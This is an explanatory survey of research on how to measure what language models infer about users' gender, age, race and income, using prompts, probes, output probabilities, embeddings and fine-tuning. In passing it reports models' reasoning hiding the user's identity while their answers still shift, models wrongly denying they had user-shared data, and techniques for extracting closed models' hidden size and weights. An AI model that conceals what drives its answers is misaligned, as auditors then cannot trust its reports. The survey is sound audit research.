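By 2023, GPT-4, Claude 2 and similar models could infer personal attributes from samples of people's writing when asked, and their first guess was right about 85% of the time. This doesn't show that they make such inferences without being asked.

*DAIQ* gave 18 open and closed models 212 questions with no hint about the writer, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?", and told them to infer the writer's gender, race, socioeconomic status, location and education. A careful reader would decline to guess, so *DAIQ* measured the *response rate*, the fraction of questions for which the model names a group.

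GPT-4.1 mini named a gender for 210 of the 212 questions, choosing "male" 157 times and "female" 53 times. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku also guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Most models that guessed described the user as male, White, urban, well educated and well off. For a question about a cruise, one model gave an assumed preference for planning ahead as its reason for guessing "female", and the distance to a cruise terminal as its reason for guessing "urban".

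The response rate mainly measures how readily a model guesses when prompted. The prompt gives step-by-step instructions for inferring the attributes and a format for the answers, so a model that writes "male" may just be following those instructions. When the researchers added an instruction to abstain without evidence, guesses about gender and race almost disappeared, although some models still guessed that the writer was well educated. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the response rate can't measure what the weights encode.

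The default guesses are still useful as a baseline. A model that answers "male" to three quarters of neutral questions will be right about many men by accident, so an outsider who tests it only on men learns very little from its correct guesses.

The researchers also tried to show that the guesses shape ordinary answers. They had three models answer each question as written, then again with the writer's gender stated. They report that the answer to the unmodified question was closer to the version written for the gender the model had guessed. For the questions that GPT-4.1 mini attributed to men, the average distance was 0.93 to the "male" version and 0.96 to the "female" one.

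This evidence is weak. The gaps are small, and the topic of a question could produce both the guess and the wording of the answer. The distances are also strangely close to 1. On the usual scale for comparing texts, that means the texts are almost unrelated, but two answers to the same question should be very similar. The numbers look more like similarity scores, where higher means closer. If so, the plain answers were closer to the version for the *other* gender, and the finding reverses.

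The ChatGPT app may also add stored notes about the user to the input, so when she asks the model directly what it assumes about her, it may be repeating those notes.

### Indirect questions and revealed belief

Neplenbroek and colleagues found that models almost never named a user's race when asked, but revealed more of it in a story about a festival. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), at the research group Transluce, turned this observation into a measurement in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*. They define a model's *revealed belief* as the user attribute assumed in its answers to follow-up questions. If someone mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, a reply in euros reveals an assumption about where the user lives.

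The procedure starts with a conversation, x, and a set of follow-up questions, z₁ to zₖ, whose answers depend on the attribute. The researcher adds each question to a copy of the conversation and collects the model's reply:

yᵢ = M([x; zᵢ])

A second language model then acts as a judge. It reads the reply and answers a multiple-choice question about whether the assistant was assuming a particular value of the attribute, with "none of the above" as one option. Choi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, because OpenAI's interface returns its probability for each option. They repeated the question with the options in different orders and took the average:

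p(a) = the judge's average probability for value a, over all replies and all orders of the options

Suppose Ruth follows her laptop question with "What exercise should I take up?" One reply suggests chair yoga, and the judge puts the probability of "65 or over" at 0.8. Another suggests swimming, and the judge puts it at 0.4. The average is 0.6. The researcher then sends the exercise question without the message about the grandson. If the average falls to 0.1, Ruth's message caused most of the assumption. If it stays at 0.6, the model gives that kind of advice to everyone.

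Choi and colleagues included a baseline comparison because Llama assumes some things by default, such as that the user is American. They kept a training example only if the intended value was the judge's most likely answer and its probability beat the baseline by more than 0.01. This margin is lenient because they collected only two replies per prompt, so chance alone could often produce a gap of that size.

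Good follow-up questions were hard to find. In the artificial examples, a hidden instruction described the user, for example as a mother of two, and the replies clearly reflected it. The real conversations in PRISM gave much fainter hints, and the follow-up question itself often determined the answer. When Choi and colleagues told Llama to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whoever the user was. For gender in Llama 3.1 8B, the only two requests that worked were one for a made-up Wikipedia information box about the user and one for a made-up obituary. Choi and colleagues found no request that worked for the larger Llama 3.1 70B, or for any attribute other than gender.

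Researchers can run the whole procedure on a closed model using only text, but they first need to try each follow-up question without a conversation and discard any that always produce the same demographic group. They may have few questions left.

### Checking revealed beliefs against activations

Choi and colleagues worked with open models, so they could check whether anything in the activations matched the revealed beliefs. They trained a *decoder*, a second copy of Llama that takes the first copy's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain English, such as "What does the model believe the user's gender is?" Its training examples covered dozens of attributes, from exercise habits to religion.

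On real PRISM conversations, they compared the decoder with the simpler method of asking Llama directly. The figures show how often each was right about the gender that users had given in a survey:

| Model | Decoder | Direct question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 26% in free text, 6% as multiple choice |

The two methods differed only modestly for the smaller model, and neither did much better than chance. The larger model did far worse when asked directly, probably because it often avoided naming a gender. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable. For less sensitive attributes in the smaller model, direct questions often did well.

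A model can be wrong about a user's gender, so the decoder's answers should be checked against the model's revealed belief rather than the user's true gender. By that measure, the decoder was right 73% of the time. It also beat a linear probe that Choi and colleagues had trained on users' true genders, which is how researchers usually train probes.

The decoder read only the activations for the user's last message, which Llama had computed before any request for an obituary. So those activations already contained information that predicts the gender in the obituary. This doesn't show that Llama had already selected a gender, because the decoder is itself a capable language model. It may have detected the conversation's topic, such as football, and predicted from that what Llama would write.

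Choi and colleagues addressed this problem by steering Llama's activations step by step until the decoder's answer changed, for example from "female" to "male", and then measuring Llama's own revealed belief. When the decoder read every layer, Llama's answers changed too. When a decoder read only one middle layer, its answer also changed, but Llama's behaviour changed much less. That decoder predicted the attribute nearly as well, so its accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

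Choi and colleagues also amplified small sets of neurons that an earlier analysis had linked to particular countries: 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. This made Llama more likely to name the country, and the decoder's answers shifted the same way, although they had never trained the decoder on such changes. Together, these results are good evidence that revealed beliefs depend on something inside Llama that also exists when nobody asks about the user. They caution that passing their tests doesn't identify one representation as the "true" one, and that a single true representation may not be well defined.

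Some of their test questions are more direct than they seem. For one set of artificial examples, they wrote the start of Llama's information box themselves, up to "gender =", which forced Llama to name a gender, as in the gym-habits experiment. A question about exercise or clothes is a better test because the model can answer it without assuming anything.

### Trying all three on the newest closed models

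In 2026, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong tested the closed models GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 with association tasks, direct questions and ordinary requests for advice, since probes were not an option. This followed the contributor's earlier work on small open models. *What gives you away* changed one feature of a message at a time, such as its spelling or an emoji, and measured how far probes for the user's gender, age and class moved in Llama 3.2 3B. Adding one emoji switched the gender probe's reading in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female.

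In the association task, the model had to invent characters and go with its first idea. Its surgeons and engineers were mostly men, and its nurses were mostly women. When the prompt gave only a character's name, the model had José earning about $42,000 and Wei about $111,000.

In the next tests, the characters became users. When José, Wei, Emily and Lakisha asked for help with a budget, the models assumed an income of $4,000 a month for all of them. Signing a request "Emily" or "Michael" didn't change the advice, but saying "I am a woman" did. When users with six different names described chest symptoms, none of the 40 replies said the symptoms were probably nothing. The models had strong associations with the names but didn't seem to apply them to users in these tasks.

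One test developed two user personas over several messages. One user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both asked the same question about salary, and the model was then asked to estimate what each user earned.

| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Aspen user | Double-shift user |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated current income | $800,000 to $1 million | About $85,000 |
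| Recommended salary | About $147,500 | About $145,000 |

The income estimates differ by a factor of about ten and the recommendations by about 2%. Claude showed the same pattern. GPT-5.6 wouldn't estimate an income but listed "Aspen" and "boarding school" as clues.

Requests about taste gave a different result. A book request that began "hii" and included a smiling emoji got more romance recommendations, while a blunt one got more science fiction and thrillers. When asked, the models consistently assumed the user who wrote "hii" was a woman. Users who seemed feminine got travel advice focused on safety and wellness, while those who seemed masculine got advice focused on surfing and nightlife. The author guesses that later training left the associations in place but limited their use to questions where it looks like personalisation rather than discrimination.

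This is plausible, but the experiments can't establish it. A fair salary depends on the job, so a model could assume the Aspen user is very rich and still have no reason to recommend a higher one. The test would be more informative if it used a question where wealth normally matters, such as how much to spend on a car. It also uses only one pair of invented users. The author gives the number of replies only for the medical test.

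The book requests differ in tone as well as in the user's apparent gender. A message with "hii" and a smiley sounds cheerful, and the author concedes that a cheerful message might prompt lighter books whoever wrote it. A partial check was possible on the small Llama model. Adding an emoji to a request for advice on turbulence made the reply talk more about anxiety, and steering the activations back towards "male" undid the change. That was one example in one small model, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the check on GPT-5.6.

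### From what a model reports to what is inside

The LessWrong author concluded from the income estimates that Gemini "had clearly picked up the class difference". The text did contain that difference, but Gemini may not have estimated the user's income until it was asked, and only then inferred it from the word "Aspen". A direct question can therefore create the inference that the researcher is looking for.

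Refusals cause the opposite error of missing information the model has. GPT-5 almost never guessed in the *DAIQ* test, and GPT-5.6 declined to name an income, but both may still represent the information. Developers can also train a model to deny having information that affects its other answers.

Studies that compare open models' reports with their activations suggest that the two often disagree. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) trained probes to predict the impression that a prompt makes on a model, using a psychological theory of how stereotypes work. The models reported their impressions inconsistently when asked, but the probes read them more consistently from the activations. The probes' readings also predicted how good the model's reply was and how much it hedged. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* similarly found that the activations of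 Llama 3.2 3B separated four age groups, although the model was poor at acknowledging the user's age.

The gap between the model's answer and the probe's reading can be much smaller for a simple question. In the emoji experiments, a model asked to name the user's gender after one neutral message answered "male" 78% of the time, while the probe classified the user as male in 85% of cases. Even here, we can't tell which figure is closer to the truth, because the probe may itself be biased towards "male". For example, it gave "My husband and I" a 97% probability of coming from a man.

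Transluce has tried to avoid self-reports. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) train assistants to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, and these assistants can reveal information that the model leaves out when asked about itself. The decoder for user attributes started as a copy of Llama because the group had earlier found that models have privileged access to their own representations. But the method only helps people who can feed activations into the copy, which outsiders can't do.

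A closed model's written reasoning might seem a better source than its answers, since the model produces it before it replies. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, tested whether Claude mentions the user in its reasoning when the user's identity matters. They gave Claude the names and email addresses of 280 people, including well-known AI researchers, and set it tasks unrelated to the person. For example, Claude chose what to do in a dilemma and then estimated how likely it was to act that way.

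This estimate was 1.4 percentage points lower on average for famous AI researchers than for ordinary users, and 5 points lower for Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character at Anthropic. Yet a judge model found an explicit mention of who the user was in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%). The true rate may be higher, because these trials used two Claude Sonnet models for which only summaries of the reasoning are available.

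They then repeated two of the tasks on 24 models from several companies. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30%. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 did so in less than 2%, although their answers still changed with the user. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

These experiments were about recognised individuals, and a model may treat "a woman in her sixties" quite differently from a famous name. They still show that when the reasoning doesn't mention a trait, that is only weak evidence that the trait had no effect. Ruth's age may have affected her laptop recommendation even if the model's reasoning never mentions it. How the model learns about the user also seems to matter. When Zhong and colleagues stated outright that the user worked on AI alignment, the reasoning mentioned it much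 more often, and switching reasoning off weakened the effect much more. An auditor who states a user's age in the prompt may therefore find it discussed openly, and wrongly expect the same when the model infers it from a remark about a grandson.

To test how much a self-report adds, the researcher can give Ruth's message to a different company's model and ask how old the writer is. If the two models' guesses agree as often as repeated guesses from the first one do, the first model's answer contains nothing that another reader couldn't have worked out from the message. Garg's word-counting classifier was a similar control for probes. The researcher should also ask about age and request the laptop in separate copies of the chat, so that neither answer can influence the other.

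## Using output probabilities, embeddings and fine-tuning

Some programming interfaces return, along with the reply, the probability of each token the model wrote and of the most likely alternatives. Developers may also sell an *embedding* service, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and a *fine-tuning* service, which trains a private copy of a model on the customer's examples. All three may help researchers study a closed model, but only the probabilities come directly from the model that answers users.

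### What a probability adds to an answer

Interfaces usually report *log-probabilities*, the natural logarithms of the probabilities. The log-probability is 0 for a probability of 1, −0.69 for 0.5, and −4.61 for 0.01. *Surprisal* is the same number without the minus sign, so an unexpected word has a high surprisal. The surprisal of a phrase is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. If "retired" has a probability of 0.1 and "engineer" has a probability of 0.2 after it, the phrase has a probability of 0.02 and a surprisal of 2.30 + 1.61 = 3.91.

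Suppose a researcher wants to know whether mentioning a knitting group changes a model's guess about the writer's gender. She sends two messages, "My friends say my laptop is too slow" and "My knitting group says my laptop is too slow". After each one, she asks the model to complete "The writer of this message is a" with one word. These are invented probabilities:

| Message | "woman" | "man" | Log of the ratio (woman/man) |
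|---|---|---|---|
| "My friends say…" | 0.20 | 0.70 | −1.25 |
| "My knitting group says…" | 0.26 | 0.62 | −0.87 |

If a researcher turns off random sampling, the model answers "man" to both messages, so the cue seems to have no effect. If she leaves sampling on and collects one answer to each message, "man" twice is still the most common outcome, at 43%. She gets "man" for the message mentioning friends and "woman" for the one mentioning a knitting group 18% of the time, and the reverse 12% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by counting answers, she would need about 770 answers to each message.

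The probabilities show the difference after one query per message. The log odds of "woman" against "man" rise by 0.38, which means the odds rise by 47%. The softmax total cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities, so the gap between the two words' scores also changes by exactly 0.38.

This precision applies only to the question she asked. She had the model complete a sentence about the writer, so the shift may reflect a guess that it makes only when asked. To find out whether the cue also affects ordinary advice, she could ask for a laptop recommendation and compare the probabilities of the first brand named.

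An interface may list only the 20 most likely tokens, and "woman" can drop off the list if the model tends to begin with "I can't tell". The probability of that answer may also be split among "woman", "lady" and "female". The numbers can vary between identical queries, so a researcher should repeat each query a few times. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found this variation in OpenAI's interface and suggested that OpenAI ran copies of the model on different hardware.

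Interfaces also tend to report probabilities only for text that the model writes. A researcher therefore can't submit the sentence "The writer is a woman" and read the surprisal of its last word. OpenAI's interface used to allow this, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) report in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that the company removed the option. The researcher has to get the model to write the word, and how she does this can affect the result.

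### What models associate with a name

In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) tested what eight models link with a person's full name. Three were small open models: Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B. Of the five closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 returned log-probabilities, while GPT-5, xAI's Grok-3 and Cohere's Command A returned only text.

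The audit covered 50 attributes, from gender and eye colour to the name of a godparent. For each attribute, Staufer and Morehouse chose up to five sentences from WikiMem, an earlier test for open models, and cut the last word to two characters, as in "Jane Doe's eye color is bl". They told the model to output the corrected word. They tried 21 fragments in each sentence, one from the person's true answer and 20 random, for up to 105 queries per person and attribute. They also sent every query with "Person" in place of the name, and subtracted the probability the model then gave the same answer, to remove what it would say about anyone.

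For each attribute, they ranked the model's answers by a score that gave 95% of the weight to how often the model gave each answer and 5% to the answer's corrected probability. They also calculated a *confidence* score, which is high when one answer dominates.

Staufer and Morehouse first compared public figures with invented people. Most models were clearly more confident about the public figures, so the method picks up something specific to real names. But the models could be confident and wrong, and several kept answering "ambidextrous" when asked about handedness. Grok-3 and GPT-5 were the most accurate, with average F1 scores of 0.54 and 0.47, and Ministral was the least accurate, with 0.16.

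They then let 303 EU residents test GPT-4o on their own names. Each participant chose three attributes and judged the answers. The top answer was right 45% of the time, but the rate depended heavily on the attribute:

| Attribute | Top answer correct |
|---|---|
| Gender | 94% |
| Number of people killed | 88% |
| Sexual orientation | 84% |
| Native language | 77% |
| Eye colour | 72% |
| Date of birth | 4% |
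| Height | 0% |

A correct answer can reveal very little. In the second row, GPT-4o was right about seven of the eight people who chose that attribute, presumably because it answered zero. A first name often reveals gender, and a surname native language. Participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background got correct answers 50% of the time, compared with 28% for the others.

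Accuracy was also higher for details that participants had seen or put online (61%) than for other details (32%). GPT-4o could have memorised facts about them, or the details people post could simply be easier to guess. For example, participants said their gender was online in 87% of cases and their height in 19%.

Staufer and Morehouse checked whether GPT-4o was simply giving the most common answer, in which case it should do badly on people with less common traits, such as blue eyes. It did fairly well on them, although some of these groups were very small.

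However, the test may have revealed some answers to the model. The random fragments always contained a vowel, so "bl", "br" and "gr" could come only from a participant's true answer. When someone with blue eyes used the tool, five of the 105 queries ended in "bl", which fits "blue" but not "brown". Five queries wouldn't change the result if the model strongly favored another color, but they could if two colors were nearly tied. Repeating the study without the true fragment would show how much this affected the results.

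The audit measures what a model associates with a name, not what it assumes about its user. The prompt "Jane Doe's eye color is" refers to a third person, and GPT-4o might never apply the same association when Jane Doe asks it for a recipe.

### What voting loses

For the three closed models that returned only text, Staufer and Morehouse replaced probabilities with votes. An answer got one vote only if it differed from the model's answer about "Person".

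Suppose a name raises the probability of "blue" from 0.55 to 0.95. The probability shifts by 0.40, but the vote doesn't change because "blue" was already the most likely answer. If another name raises "blue" from 0.48 to 0.52 and it overtakes "brown", the vote changes even though the shift is a tenth as large. Votes therefore depend on which answer was already most likely, as well as on how strongly the model associates the answer with the name.

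The voting models still recovered many facts about famous people, so votes can detect strong associations. Staufer and Morehouse advise treating the resulting scores as relative signals and not comparing them with scores based on probabilities. Grok-3's lead over GPT-4o on accuracy is therefore hard to interpret.

Cutting words into fragments also changes what the test measures. Staufer and Morehouse compared the fragment version with the original test, which scores complete sentences, on Llama 3.1 8B, where they could run both. Of 5,478 sentences, the original test classed 2,599 as memorised and the fragment version classed 2,931, but only 1,598 sentences were classed as memorised by both. Two unrelated tests with the same totals would share about 1,390 by chance. For gender, the original test classed 6% of sentences as memorised and the fragment version 54%. Wording also mattered, as Llama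 correctly completed a Finnish footballer's "birthplace is mi" as Mikkeli but ranked Mikkeli much lower when the sentence said "birth location".

### The geometry of output scores

A model calculates its scores by multiplying the final activations by a matrix:

s = W h

Here h is the list of M activations after the last layer, W has M columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary, and s is the list of scores. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while M is usually a few thousand, so a few thousand numbers determine all 100,000 scores.

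For example, suppose M is 2 and the vocabulary has three tokens, with these rows in W:

- "light": (1, 0)
- "fast": (0, 1)
- "cheap": (1, 1)

If h is (2, 1), the scores are 2, 1 and 3. If h is (5, −1), they are 5, −1 and 4. The score for "cheap" is always the sum of the other two, so this model can only produce scores on a plane in three-dimensional space.

The same holds for many messages at once. Put the scores for n messages side by side as the columns of a table S, and the activations for the same messages as the columns of a table H. Then:

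S = W H, so rank(S) ≤ M

The *rank* of a table is the size of its largest set of columns in which no column is a weighted sum of the others. W has only M columns, so the rank of S can't exceed M, however many messages there are. If W and H both have rank M, so does S.

Interfaces that report log-probabilities don't give the scores, but this makes little difference. Each log-probability is the token's score minus the logarithm of the softmax total, which is the same for every token. Subtracting the average log-probability from each one removes that constant, and the results still lie in a space of at most M dimensions.

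In 2024, two research groups used this fact to learn the size of closed models. Carlini and colleagues found an M of 1,024 for OpenAI's older model ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also determined M for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and OpenAI confirmed the figure but asked them not to publish it. Finlayson and colleagues independently estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo's M was 4,096. They measured about 4,600, but settled on 4,096 because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would make the measurement too high.

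The rank measures how many dimensions a model uses, which may be fewer than its design allows. GPT-2 Small has 768 activations in each vector, but Carlini and colleagues measured a rank of 757 because the model barely uses the other 11 dimensions.

They also recovered W itself for ada and babbage, up to an unknown M by M matrix G. The scores alone are not enough to determine G, because (W G)(G⁻¹ h) = W h for any invertible G. The same ambiguity appears in Roeder and colleagues' theorem.

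Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the method harder or more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues thought the companies should consider keeping this access because it lets customers check what they are using. If a model's scores change but stay in the same M-dimensional space, the developer has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the space changes, the developer has probably retrained the whole model. This would help an auditor comparing results from March and September, but the check needs far more complete probabilities than interfaces normally return.

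### Why the last layer is a poor place to look

An outsider with the complete scores would have almost all the information in the last layer's activations. If no column of W is redundant, she can calculate h from s, up to the unknown matrix G, so any linear probe on the final activations has an equivalent that works on the scores. With only 20 log-probabilities, she has just 19 independent differences between scores, each a weighted sum of the several thousand numbers in h. The 20 tokens also change from one message to the next.

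Even complete scores might not reveal what the model inferred in earlier layers. Ruth's model might estimate her age in layer 15 and use the estimate in layer 20 to favour simple laptops. By layer 32, the activations only need to determine the next token, so they may or may not still carry a trace of her age. An outsider would see a higher score for a simple laptop, but a model that reacted only to the word "slow" could give the same score. The age estimate might also be in the activations at "grandson" rather than at the token where the reply begins.

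Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend their method past the last layer, because the earlier layers are not linear. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* shows that an outsider can detect when the layer before the last passes its information through a narrow bottleneck. This reveals the bottleneck's width, but not whether it carries any information about the user.

### Embedding services

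An embedding service converts texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, which is useful for search. These lists can seem like a substitute for the missing activations. A researcher could embed a thousand messages from users of known ages, train a probe on the resulting lists, and find that it predicts age well.

Embeddings usually come from a different model than the chat model, one the developer trained for search. In 2025, Anthropic didn't offer its own embedding model and recommended one from another company, Voyage AI. A successful age probe on these embeddings would show that the messages contain clues about age, but not whether Claude uses them.

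Embeddings are more useful as a control. Garg compared probes with a classifier that counts words, and a classifier trained on embeddings is a stronger baseline. If this classifier predicts users' ages as well as the chat model does when asked, the chat model's guesses show only that the text contains clues to age.

Researchers also use embeddings to measure how much two replies differ, as *DAIQ* appears to have done. But the embedding model may have learned demographic associations too. If it places "nursing" close to "woman", a reply about nursing careers will look more feminine, whatever the chat model assumed about the user.

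### Fine-tuning services

A researcher can use a fine-tuning service to train a copy of the chat model. She uploads conversations labelled with the users' ages, trains the copy to answer "under 65" or "65 or over", and tests it on new conversations. She sees only the copy's answers, not its weights or activations.

Fine-tuning a copy of the model to predict a trait such as age resembles training a probe, except that fine-tuning changes the weights. If the copy predicts age well, either the original already represented age or the copy learned to during fine-tuning. Even salary model B, which never computes the user's gender, could learn to use "nurse" and "Emily" as clues to it.

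The number of examples a fine-tuned copy needs is a better guide than its final accuracy to what the model had already learned. If the copy needs 20 labelled conversations to predict age and a word-counting classifier needs 2,000, the copy is using something it learned before fine-tuning. That could be general knowledge of how older people write, which the original model might never apply to its users. A second control is to fine-tune another copy on labels the model is unlikely to represent, such as whether the user's name has an even number of letters. If both copies learn equally quickly, the speed is not evidence that the model represents age in particular.

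Fine-tuning might also separate what a model can infer from what it will say. A researcher could train a copy to state its guesses about users' hobbies and jobs, then ask it about age, which never appeared in the training examples. If the original declined to answer and the copy guesses correctly, training probably changed whether the model answers more than its ability to infer age.

A fine-tuned copy's advice is poor evidence about the original model. Training the copy to state users' ages may strengthen the link between age and its other answers. If the copy then recommends simpler laptops to older people, a researcher can't tell whether the original did too.

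### What interfaces offer in late 2026

Access to these signals changes quickly, and OpenAI has been withdrawing several of them. OpenAI's *Changelog* and *model guidance* describe its newest models, and it also publishes a schedule of retirements. The first two rows of the table come from the name audit, and the entry for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 comes from *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a customer's post on OpenAI's forum.

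| Signal | Model or service | What outsiders get | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.0 | Up to 20 likeliest tokens at each step | Audit published February 2026 |
| Probabilities | GPT-5, Grok-3, Command A | None | Audit published February 2026 |
| Probabilities | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | Available with reasoning off, but missing when the reply had to follow a set data format | Early 2026 |
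| Probabilities | GPT-6 Astra | None, and no control over random sampling | From 3 September 2026 |
| Fine-tuning | OpenAI's self-service platform | Closed to organisations that had never used it | From 7 May 2026 |
| Fine-tuning | OpenAI's self-service platform | Closed to organisations that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days | From 2 July 2026 |
| Fine-tuning | OpenAI's self-service platform | No new training for anyone | From 6 January 2027 |
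| Tuned models | Versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Shut down with the original models | 14 January 2027 |

As of 2025, Anthropic's interface for Claude returned no token probabilities either.

Output probabilities are harder to use with the newest models, which write out reasoning before they answer. The forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message from OpenAI's interface: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Even if the interface did return the probabilities, they would be harder to interpret because they depend on the reasoning that precedes the answer. One run might conclude that the writer is probably a man and give "man" a probability of 0.99, while another might reach the opposite conclusion and give "woman" 0.99. To estimate how often the model says "woman", the researcher would again have to collect many replies.

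Researchers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI also lists the setting for GPT-6.1 Terra. Researchers would still need to check whether these models return probabilities with reasoning off. Many people use the models with reasoning on, which can change the results considerably. In Apsel and Jones's association tests, Claude Opus 4.1 was far less biased with reasoning on.

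The retirements also limit how long anyone can check earlier results. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, after which nobody will be able to repeat the parts of the name audit that used those models through its standard interface. Anyone who has saved the weights of Llama 3.1 8B can repeat the part that used it at any time.

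## Comparing outside measurements with internal ones

Open models let a researcher take both kinds of measurement on the same conversations. She can run Llama 3.1 8B herself, read its activations after Ruth's message, and then question it as any outsider would. If the outside methods agree with the internal ones, she has some reason to trust them on a closed model, whose activations she can't read.

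A researcher would start with a few hundred conversations and apply a probe for age to the activations at the end of each. Then, in separate copies of each conversation, she would ask how old the user is, ask for exercise advice, and record the probabilities the model assigns to "old" and "young" as descriptions of the user. She should compare the results conversation by conversation, because matching totals can hide disagreement about individual users. If the probe labels 25 of 100 users as older, and the exercise advice also assumes an older person in 25 cases, the two methods may have picked out the same 25 users or completely different ones. By chance alone, about six users would appear in both groups.

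When outside and internal measurements disagree, either could be wrong, since probes also make errors. Some studies therefore use cases where the researchers know the answer in advance, because the user states her demographic group or because they trained the model to assume it.

### When users state their group

Neplenbroek and colleagues made the fullest comparison in *Reading Between the Prompts*. In some of their simulated conversations, the user opens by stating an age, gender, race or income level, then spends six rounds asking about neutral things such as bread or watching films. They checked in four ways whether the model had retained the attribute:

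- A probe read the activations after the inserted words "I think the race of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute.
- Surprisal showed which group's name the model found least surprising after the same words.
- A direct question asked, for example, "What is my race?"
- Five indirect questions per attribute asked for things like films about people from the user's background. An answer counted only if it contained a keyword for the user's group and for no other group.

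These are some of the results after six rounds, as the share of conversations in which each method gave the stated group:

| Model and attribute | Probe | Surprisal | Direct question | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, race | 91.0% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 89.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, income | 99.0% | 99.8% | 97.4% | 21.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, race | 99.8% | 91.6% | 41.4% | 57.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, income | 99.8% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
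| OLMo 2 7B, race | 74.5% | 72.1% | 0.7% | 38.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B, gender | 44.1% | 90.4% | 4.3% | 43.8% |

For race in Llama, all four methods agree. For income in Gemma, the two methods that use the model's internals give opposite results to the two that use its answers. Gemma answered the direct question about income correctly 61% of the time straight after the introduction but never after six rounds, while the probe and surprisal hardly changed. Someone who saw only the answers would conclude that Gemma had forgotten the user's income. Across the models, when a model named no group, it mostly replied that it had no access to personal data unless the user had shared it, although in these conversations the user had.

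The probe's 99.8% result is weaker than it sounds, because the introduction is still in the input after six rounds and the inserted sentence prompts the model to look back at it. A program that searched the text for "low income" would do as well, which is Garg's point about the word-only baseline.

In the last row, the probe and surprisal give conflicting results. Judged by the probe, OLMo had lost track of most users' gender, but the correct gender still had the lowest surprisal in 90% of conversations. The probe is more likely to be wrong. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes only on opening messages (between 442 and 1,282 per attribute), and the probes reached 100% accuracy on those messages. Activations six rounds into a conversation may differ enough that the probes no longer work.

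The figures for indirect questions are too low for a different reason. The authors read a sample of answers and found that the keywords didn't catch Llama offering "budget-friendly" options to low-income users and "high-end" ones to high-income users. Llama also answered some Hispanic users in Spanish, and Gemma sent some Asian users to a Lunar New Year festival without mentioning that they were Asian. An answer that compared a Black user's health risks with those of White women also failed, because it counted as naming two groups. A second model acting as judge, as in the Transluce work, would probably have caught many of these cases.

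### When users only hint at it

In other conversations the user gives no group but mentions things stereotypically associated with one. Here no answer is correct, since a Norwegian can like miso soup. Neplenbroek and colleagues compared these conversations with neutral ones and reported how much more often each method gave the stereotyped group. These are changes in percentage points:

| Model and stereotype | Probe | Surprisal | Direct question | Indirect questions |
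|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Asian | +91.4 | +97.6 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Gemma, female | +57.0 | +22.8 | 0 | +19.8 |
| Llama, Asian | +24.6 | +0.8 | 0 | +23.7 |
| Llama, Hispanic | +53.8 | +74.4 | 0 | +34.3 |
| OLMo, female | 0 | +58.0 | 0 | +6.0 |

Direct questions missed the shift every time. For Asian stereotypes, the percentage measured by indirect questions rose about as much as the probe's in Llama but not at all in Gemma, where the internal shift was far larger. A researcher who had validated indirect questions only on Llama would have trusted them on Gemma and wrongly concluded that it had not shifted. Even in Llama, the match is only between overall percentages, because the study reports each method's results separately and doesn't say whether both methods detected the shift in the same conversations.

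With Llama, surprisal can also miss a shift that the model's answers reveal because, like the votes in the name audit, this method records only which answer comes first. "White" was the least surprising race in 99.6% of Llama's neutral conversations, so Asian cues could make "Asian" much more probable without putting it first. Gemma and OLMo defaulted to "Black" in 98% and 94% of neutral conversations. None of these users had said anything about race, but surprisal scored this way has no "unknown" option, so the result is always a race. An outsider with access to probabilities can avoid both problems by comparing the odds with a neutral baseline.

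The probes had a "no information" option, and for race in Llama and OLMo they returned it almost every time in neutral conversations. They did badly on age, however. The Gemma probe classified the user as a child in all the neutral conversations, and the Llama probe did so in 90% of them, though nothing about bread or water suggests a child. An auditor who saw only the probe results might report that these models treat everyone as a child. The models' answers to indirect questions almost never mentioned children in those conversations, and these answers are probably more reliable than the probes here.

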